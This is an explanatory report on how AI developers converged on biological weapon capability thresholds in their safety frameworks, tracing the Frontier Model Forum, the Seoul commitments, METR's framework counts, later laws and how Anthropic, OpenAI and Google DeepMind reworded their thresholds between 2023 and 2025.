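# How AI developers came to share a biological risk threshold: the Frontier Model Forum, the Seoul commitments, shared testers and staff

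## What a biological capability threshold is

A biological capability threshold is a stated ability, usually to help with biological weapons, that obliges an AI developer to assess a model further or protect it better once the model has it. Developers set these thresholds themselves and publish them in safety policies, the earliest of which appeared in September 2023. By May 2025, all six companies in the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry body for AI safety, had such a threshold. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), these were typically based on the same criterion, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

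Several companies set a single threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most have further thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that automates AI research. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four conditions for setting a threshold. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm must be potentially very large, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be able to happen quickly or irreversibly. A deliberate epidemic plainly meets the conditions on size and speed. It is much harder to establish whether a given model adds danger beyond what a search engine allows. The concept of uplift is meant to measure this added danger.

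### Uplift, novices and baselines

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search. In an invented example, 20 of 100 volunteers with only a search engine write a laboratory plan that an expert judges workable, compared with 30 of 100 similar volunteers who also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The choice of measure matters more when few people succeed. A rise from one in 100 to three in 100 is a small increase of two percentage points, but it is also a factor of three. A threshold that refers only to "significant" help does not specify which measure to use.

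Novice uplift, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift", is uplift to people with little or no relevant scientific training. The novices in these policies usually have some education, though. OpenAI's threshold covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's gives an undergraduate science degree as its example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes excerpts from both policies and is by METR, a research organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models.

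A model's uplift to novices can differ from its uplift to experts. OpenAI judged that its model o1-preview could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, and rated the risk medium. It wrote that without safeguards, a later product, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. According to the Forum, developers worry about novices in particular because a model might give people with few resources an ability that only a small number of well-resourced groups had before.

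The baseline is the set of tools and information against which a developer measures uplift, and developers disagree about whether it should stay fixed. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta compare theirs with whatever is publicly available now. Suppose a developer must act when uplift reaches 15 points, and three models in turn raise the success rate from 20 to 30 percent, from 30 to 40 and from 40 to 50. If each model joins the baseline once the public has it, each adds only ten points and the developer never has to act. Measured against the original 20 percent, the second model shows an uplift of 20 points, and the developer must act. The Forum calls this gradual build-up under a moving baseline "risk creep". But a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while competitors release similar models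 with weaker protections, and it does not reflect how the world's other dangers have changed since the chosen year.

Uplift on written tasks also falls short of the ability to make a weapon. The Forum's experts cautioned that information alone may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. The strongest evidence on novices therefore comes from wet-lab trials, in which participants do physical laboratory work instead of written tasks.

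### Frameworks and the if-then form

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and states what happens when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, which says it introduced the concept in 2023, counted twelve published policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Developers first adopted these policies voluntarily, but METR's comparison now also includes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

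The core of a framework is a conditional promise. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a biological weapon, the developer will have safeguards in place before releasing it. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. They include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of use, checks on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without any of the filters.

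If-then commitments are attractive because a company can make them before the danger exists. It doesn't have to pay for heavy protections years too early, and it has less room to delay them once they are needed. Such a commitment involves two judgements, which the Forum treats separately. The first is whether the model has the dangerous ability, and the second is whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release or further training. Two companies can therefore agree word for word on the "if" and still release very different products, because they disagree about the "then" or about the evidence that the "if" has come true.

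### Four kinds of threshold

A developer could use other kinds of threshold. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a February 2025 brief, covers compute, risk and outcome-based thresholds as well as capability thresholds.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this amount easily and calculate it in advance. Until now, models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But computation is a crude measure of biological danger, since better algorithms may give a small model a dangerous skill while a much larger one has only harmless skills. The Forum would use a compute threshold at best as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

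A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. It might allow, for example, no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. Of the thresholds listed, this kind most directly addresses what the public cares about. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. No such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so any number would rest largely on expert guesses. People would also have to agree on how much risk a model's benefits justify.

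Outcome-based thresholds start from a harm the developer wants to prevent and work backwards to scenarios that would produce it. Meta is the main example. In one of its scenarios, a small group of people with low or moderate skill consistently carries out complex wet-lab protocols, and Meta's staff assess how far a model would uniquely enable this. These thresholds are clearly linked to real harm, but it is hard to write realistic scenarios that together cover every route to it, and any route left out goes untested.

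A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. It is a more direct indicator of danger than the amount of computation used to train the model, and developers can test for it today, unlike the probability of a catastrophe. It does not account for who will have access to the model or what other barriers would keep a user from obtaining a weapon. The Forum regards it as a workable compromise, and developers have chosen this kind of threshold most often.

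The last two kinds of threshold overlap. METR counts Meta's policy among the nine with capability thresholds, but the Forum uses Meta as an example of the outcome-based kind. The novice threshold fits partly in both, because it describes what a person achieves with a model's help as well as how the model performs. A model's score on a biology exam is therefore not enough to show whether the model has crossed it. Someone has to judge what a novice could do with a model that earned that score, and companies with the same threshold may judge differently.

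### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In a joint text, published as *Frontier Model Forum* by both Anthropic (2023) and Google, they promised safety research, shared best practices, exchange of information with governments and a public library of tests. The text did not mention biological weapons. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before governments at an AI summit in Seoul announced voluntary safety pledges by companies. The Forum required both newcomers to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of safety work.

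Those six are still the members, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, and its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, shows no later additions. The Forum defines a frontier model fairly broadly for membership. Under *Our mission*, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Some developers with their own safety policies, including xAI and NVIDIA, are not members.

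The Forum is a small non-profit, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its board consists of one executive from each member, most of them from policy or public affairs. The specialist work on biology takes place in its AI-bio workstream, where biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies meet every two months to discuss threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page lists "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds" in biology among the group's aims, so the members were working towards similar thresholds.

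It is harder to establish how far the meetings produced the shared threshold. The group publishes its briefs only after domain experts have reviewed them, because a detailed account of how AI might help with weapons could itself help someone build them. The Forum's list of publications contains no minutes of the discussions behind the briefs, and the briefs can show what the members agreed on but not who persuaded whom.

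### Channels, dates and checks

The Forum is one of five channels through which a wording could have passed between companies. The second is the Seoul pledges, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks. The third is outside testers, some of them government institutes, which assess developers' models under contract or agreement. Several have worked for more than one company. The fourth is tests and experiments that developers have paid for jointly. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, supported the biosecurity group SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. The fifth is people who draft and apply thresholds, some of whom have changed employers and taken their ideas with them.

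The channels overlap, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the shared threshold. *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that signed in Seoul, and all five belonged to the Forum by then.

Developers are still setting up arrangements of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan who hoped for a launch by early 2027. Later in September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits that covers biosecurity among other dangers. The National Law Review's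 *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and has no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, are not among the six.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Forum | Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework | METR |
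| Late 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Frontier Model Forum |
| 1 April 2024 | The AI Safety Fund opens its first round of grants | Frontier Model Forum |
| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Forum | Frontier Model Forum |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Besley; METR |
| 28 March 2025 | The Forum announces an agreement among members to share information on threats and dangerous capabilities | Frontier Model Forum |
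| 12 May 2025 | The Forum publishes its brief on a common biosafety threshold | Frontier Model Forum |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks | METR |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms work on a standards body with Anthropic and Google | The Straits Times |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | The National Law Review |

Similar wording does not by itself show that any channel carried it, and three checks help to separate influence from coincidence.

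The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2025 cannot have shaped the thresholds in its appendix, because the companies had already published them. The expert meetings that led up to the brief could have, if they were held early enough.

An unusual phrase or number that appears first in a tester's report and then in a company's policy would be good evidence that the company took it from the tester. A word such as "significantly" is poor evidence, because almost anyone drafting a threshold would use it. Anthropic chose 2023 as its baseline year and OpenAI chose 2021, which suggests that they did not simply copy a shared template, since that would probably have given them the same year.

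A common source could explain why the companies' thresholds are alike. Concern about AI helping untrained attackers was already in print when most companies wrote their policies, and the Forum's brief cites a 2023 paper by Sandbrink and a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. METR's excerpts include novice thresholds from Magic, a developer of coding models, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Neither belongs to the Forum, so a company did not need to be a member to arrive at the idea. Magic and G42 may have drawn on the same literature, or read the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published online.

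## The Seoul commitments and the duty to publish thresholds

G42 signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and Magic joined in February 2025, so both had promised governments that they would publish a safety policy. Twenty companies had made that promise by then, more than three times the Forum's membership. Because so many companies signed, the commitments are an obvious candidate for the source of the shared threshold.

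### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. It was the second in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, which included Amazon, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. The commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

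AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, hosts the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text lists eight numbered commitments under three headings, called outcomes.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and contains five of the eight commitments. Companies assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They set thresholds (II), explain how safeguards will keep risks within them (III), set out what they will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). Outcome 2 covers accountability, and under its one commitment companies assign the roles and resources needed to carry out the first five (VI). Outcome 3 covers transparency. Companies report publicly on their progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out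 of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks (VIII).

In the preamble, the companies also promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for severe threats, and to work toward sharing information.

Under Commitment II, the one that bears on biological thresholds, companies agreed to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The clause does not specify who decides which risks are intolerable, but in practice each company does, because it writes its own framework. The thresholds apply to the danger a model would pose without safeguards. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable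 risk.

A closing note in the commitments allows companies to define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, where the model is used, or other factors. The only requirement for a threshold's form is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. A company could therefore meet commitment II with a threshold based on capability or on the probability of disaster.

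Companies were to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they had their headquarters. For nine of the sixteen companies, that country was the United States. The companies also promised that their thresholds would align with international agreements to which those governments are party. A government that advised several companies could have steered them toward the same wording, but "as appropriate" left each company free to decide whether to consult its government.

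Commitment IV contains the strongest promise. Companies develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, stays below the threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". If a company finds that its model could guide a biology undergraduate through making a dangerous virus, the model has crossed the threshold, but the company may still release it if it judges that its filters and access checks reduce the danger enough. The promise to stop applies only when the company concludes that no safeguard would be enough, and there is no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead. The companies did reserve the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they give their reasons in public.

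The words "biological", "weapon" and "novice" do not appear in the Seoul commitments. The closest references are to severe and novel threats and to foreseeable misuse. Biology could enter indirectly, since thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements that governments had joined, and most governments are party to the Biological Weapons Convention. But a signatory could have met every commitment with a framework that covered only some other severe danger.

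### The ministers' plan for shared thresholds

Governments were more specific the next day, 22 May. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments the day before.

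The term "non-state actor" covers any person or group that does not act for a government, so a well-funded sect with trained microbiologists would qualify. The novice threshold instead concerns a person's training. The ministers also named no baseline, so it is unclear whether help that a search engine could equally give would count.

The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their statement expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, but the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

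That summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held an expert session there on thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the session, reports no agreed threshold. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met representatives of the Forum, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, among others. Some participants doubted that AI could have a numerical limit like aviation's, where the US regulator accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed.

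The participants had already noticed that companies often set capability thresholds in the same areas (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy), and some warned against groupthink. The organisers closed with open questions about how to measure thresholds, how to build consensus on them and what should happen when a model crosses one. Nine months after the ministers announced their plan, the organisers described the Paris discussions as the start of setting thresholds together. The companies that published frameworks that month therefore appear to have had no agreed intergovernmental threshold to copy.

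### Who published, and when

More companies signed the commitments just before the Paris deadline. A 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new companies, which the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

In the first public count after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully met the commitments. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the same tracker's results. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project judged the content of the policies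 as well as whether they existed, and it found the risk thresholds vague even among the companies that did best.

METR's counts are more lenient because they measure only whether a framework was published. Its March 2025 edition covers twelve frameworks, up from three in August 2024. xAI's was still a draft, and the file METR linked to has 20 February in its name, ten days after the Paris summit opened. NVIDIA was also slow to publish. An undated earlier copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven frameworks and names NVIDIA among the signatories that had not yet published.

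By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft with a finished framework, but no other company had joined the twelve. A later copy of METR's list shows six signatories that had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither company among the twelve.

| Status in METR's lists, December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
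| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework with a capability threshold | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic |
| Framework without a capability threshold | Cohere, Naver | NVIDIA |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row, along with Mistral, which is based in France, the host of the deadline summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine leading developers, covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, while the other five signatories among the nine had one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, had no published framework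 either.

Publishing a framework is also a weak test of whether a company has met commitment IV. In March 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. By December the counts had risen to nine and eight, because xAI had added a condition on deployment and NVIDIA one on development. Cohere had neither. A company can be among the twelve without having written down when it would stop, even though the promise to stop was the one governments had publicised most.

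*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, as the paper acknowledges. Its criticism that the companies' commitments are vague is more serious for commitment II, because the vagueness makes it difficult to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has kept its word.

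### How many frameworks set the threshold at novices

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological, chemical or CBRN weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which addresses risks to the businesses that buy its models, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse and NVIDIA lists CBRN as a risk category, but METR finds no capability threshold in either framework. The other nine companies have thresholds that apply to biology.

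Seven of the nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) define at least one threshold by the limited skill of the person the model would help. G42's threshold is about someone with only introductory biology experience, while Amazon's refers to anyone who is not an expert in the subject. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with, for example, a scientific or technical education who wants to make a known weapon, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

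Google DeepMind's threshold in the December comparison concerns people with low to medium resources. Resources and training often go together, but a threshold for people with limited resources would cover a poor virologist and not a rich amateur, while one for people with limited training would do the reverse.

xAI's threshold is of another kind altogether. METR quotes a rule that xAI's model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark, which the company built with SecureBio. The rule has a number in it, which few other thresholds do, but the number measures how often the model refuses. A model could know enough to coach a novice through the whole process and still pass, as long as it usually declined.

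Seven of the twenty signatories had published a novice threshold by December 2025, and five of those seven belong to the Forum. The Forum or its members' shared concerns may therefore have mattered more than the Seoul signature, although Forum members are also large companies with the staff to write detailed policies.

### Where the biological wording came from

The Seoul commitments gave companies a duty to publish thresholds, a date and a general structure. The text has no biological wording, so that came from elsewhere, and the best evidence suggests it came from the frameworks that were already public.

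The duty to publish thresholds prescribed little about what companies' frameworks had to contain. Cohere signed the same text as Anthropic and Amazon but published a framework with no biological content. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had hinted at this in his statement for the Seoul announcement, where he welcomed a growing focus on concerns such as misinformation, data security and bias. Meta worked backwards from scenarios of harm to set its thresholds, while xAI counted its model's refusals.

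The deadline probably led some companies to publish their frameworks sooner. Governments had asked for publication by February 2025, and nine more companies entered METR's comparison between August 2024 and March 2025. NVIDIA signed on 7 February and had a framework in METR's March edition, which suggests that signing prompted it to publish, though it may have signed because its framework was nearly ready. Six signatories published nothing, so the promise alone was not enough to make every company publish.

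A company that began writing its framework after Seoul could draw on existing frameworks and guidance. In August 2024, less than six months before the deadline, METR described the elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks shared, and presented excerpts from them as expanding on the high-level aims of the Seoul commitments. METR also wrote example frameworks, and the Forum published a brief on what a framework should contain. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, had said that the Forum looked forward to helping put the commitments into practice.

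METR's March 2025 edition comes closest to a direct test of copying. METR checked whether the nine newer frameworks had nine components it had found in the three older ones, such as capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for halting development. Six of the newer frameworks had capability thresholds, eight had measures to protect weights, four had conditions for halting development and all nine had a policy on updates. This is considerable overlap, but METR chose the components because the older frameworks shared them, so the test could not show what the newer ones had added. The Seoul text also mentions protecting weights and halting development, so a company could have taken those components from there.

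Distinctive phrases and structures are better evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later framework has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical, the four grades that OpenAI used in its 2023 framework. Microsoft's medium grade covers helping an existing expert with a known CBRN threat. This closely resembles the finding that led OpenAI to rate o1-preview medium, which was also about experts and known biological threats. Four-step scales are common in risk management, so the shared grades alone are weak evidence, but the similarity in what the two companies rate as medium is less likely to be a coincidence.

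The closest match is between thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic's uses the same phrase with "compute" added before "scaling". Clearly, either one company took the wording from the other or both took it from a common source, but the match does not show who wrote it first.

None of the phrases in these examples is about novices, though, and the companies' wording differs most when they describe the novice. The term "non-state actors", which the ministers contributed, appears in none of the biological thresholds that METR quotes. This suggests that companies borrowed the structure of earlier frameworks more directly than the definition of the person a model might help.

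*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the best single framework a score of 34 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the others would score 54 percent. If the companies had copied one another wholesale, combining their best practices would raise the score much less, so the results are consistent with partial borrowing. But the scores cover whole frameworks, so two companies could differ on governance and still agree on biology.

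### From promise to law

Legislators have since built on the same documents. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Until formal standards arrive, in August 2027 or later, companies can follow the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

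The Code is stricter than the Seoul text about how thresholds are defined. Signatories must define risk tiers by model capabilities, which were only one option in the Seoul text. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Mistral, which has published no framework under its Seoul promise, has agreed to define such tiers under the Code.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. New York has also passed the RAISE Act, a law on safety protocols for large developers.

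| Text | Biological danger | Whom the model helps | Degree of help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Chemical or biological weapons and their delivery | Non-state actors | "Meaningfully assist" |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks or accidents | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater impact |
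| California's Senate Bill 53 | Creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance" |

Neither the Code nor the Californian law uses the novice criterion. The Code comes close when it refers to barriers to entry, which are highest for people without training. But it also covers models that make an attack worse, which is mainly a worry about experts. The Californian test depends on how much help a model gives, regardless of who receives it, so advice that enabled a trained chemist to build a weapon could count. A developer that tested only for novice uplift would miss part of what each text covers.

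These texts came too late to explain the original thresholds. METR had already collected nine of them in March 2025, five months before the obligations under the EU's AI Act began. The thresholds may instead have influenced the texts. California's phrase "expert-level assistance" resembles the "expert-level guidance" in Magic's threshold and the "expert-level, interactive instruction" in Amazon's, though it is a natural phrase that a legislator could have chosen independently.

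Legal deadlines may now be prompting developers to publish their frameworks, as the Paris summit did in 2025. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. But Senate Bill 53 lets developers choose and revise their own thresholds. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, in which the promise not to develop or deploy does not depend on competitors.

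## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reworded their thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, though Google DeepMind's was only four days old. Each issued a revision within eleven months of signing. If contact between the companies produced the shared biological threshold, the revisions should resemble one another more than the first versions did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved closer in how they described the person a model might help, but Google DeepMind moved away from both.

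### The first wordings

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with a baseline such as "search engines and textbooks".

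This definition does not mention novices. Anthropic expected the added risk to come first from "non-state attackers", among whom it included terrorist groups, hackers and industrial spies. Like "non-state actors", the term ministers used in Seoul, this does not specify a level of training. The closest Anthropic came to a novice criterion was "proliferating capabilities", one of three ways it thought a model might raise the risk.

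Three months later, on 18 December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded CBRN risk largely by the training of the person helped. It rated a model medium risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts making a known threat. The rating rose to high if that assistance enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make one, and to critical if it enabled "anyone" to do so. OpenAI reasoned that experts posed a limited danger because they already had the knowledge and had reputations to lose, and that extending the ability to people with basic training would be a major change. It also rated a model high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, against which vaccines and other defences would be weak or missing.

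OpenAI promised to release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to medium, and to continue developing it only if they reduced the risk to high. It compared models with "textbooks, search engines", the same two resources Anthropic had named.

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024. Version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* covered four domains, including biosecurity, where the threshold was about a non-expert. Anthropic had published its framework first, but OpenAI was the first of the three companies to use the novice criterion in a published framework.

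### Who the model helps

Anthropic adopted a novice criterion in October 2024. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering. An appendix adds that these people have funding and up to a year to spend, but "no initial specialized expertise".

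Anthropic's reason for concern was close to the one OpenAI had given the year before. Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a disaster, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. The revision also tied safeguards to particular capabilities rather than to broad classes of model, as the 2023 version had done.

OpenAI's wording then moved towards Anthropic's. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, the high threshold concerns "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)". This replaced OpenAI's earlier wording, "basic training in a relevant field", and is almost the same as the phrase Anthropic had published six months before. Two drafters could arrive at such a short phrase separately, but OpenAI already had a workable definition and replaced it with one closer to a competitor's.

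OpenAI also removed most of its risk scale. It dropped the low and medium grades because it had not used them in running the framework. It cut the separate critical grade for helping "anyone" make a known weapon, and the part of the high grade about helping experts develop new threats. The only new threats still covered are "highly dangerous" ones, which are critical. A model that helped a specialist develop a mild new threat would have been high risk in 2023, but under the 2025 text it is below the high threshold unless it also helps novices.

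*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February and hosted by the policy archive AGORA, replaced the non-expert in the threshold with a "low-resourced" actor. By version 3.0 in September, which METR quotes, the threshold covered "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's definition instead assumes that the attacker has funding but lacks training.

| Date | Company | Whom the model helps | Weapons covered |
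| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | No one specified; non-state attackers expected first | Any catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons tested first |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | CBRN |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A non-expert | Biological |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | CBRN |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | CBRN |
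| April 2025 | OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Biological and chemical |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors | CBRN |

The table also shows that Google DeepMind widened its threshold from biological weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI began with all four and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI explained that a nuclear bomb requires fissile material and classified expertise, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It kept chemical weapons but gave priority to testing for biological ones, and it treats those results as indicators for both.

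### What counts as help, and compared with what

The threshold appears in two forms in Anthropic's revision. In the main text, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix it must help them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen, but not through releasing it, would meet the threshold in the appendix but arguably not the one in the main text. OpenAI's novice threshold requires only that the person can "create" a known threat.

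Anthropic said in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of the CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, treats the list as sensitive, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The published threshold therefore only summarizes what Anthropic tests for. Other Forum members may know much more about Anthropic's threshold than its policy reveals, and outsiders cannot check whether the private lists have converged.

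The baselines were almost identical at first but later diverged. Anthropic replaced search engines and textbooks with "2023-level online resources", saying it wanted to measure how much risk the current generations of models were creating. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

The two-year gap between the baselines matters because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Laboratory advice that a novice can get from a 2023 chatbot but not from a search engine counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline. Under Anthropic's 2024 baseline, the answer depends on whether a chatbot is an online resource. Anthropic's 2023 wording excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, but the 2024 wording does not mention them. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, as quoted by METR, describes a baseline "without generative AI", which agrees with OpenAI's approach and does not depend on a year.

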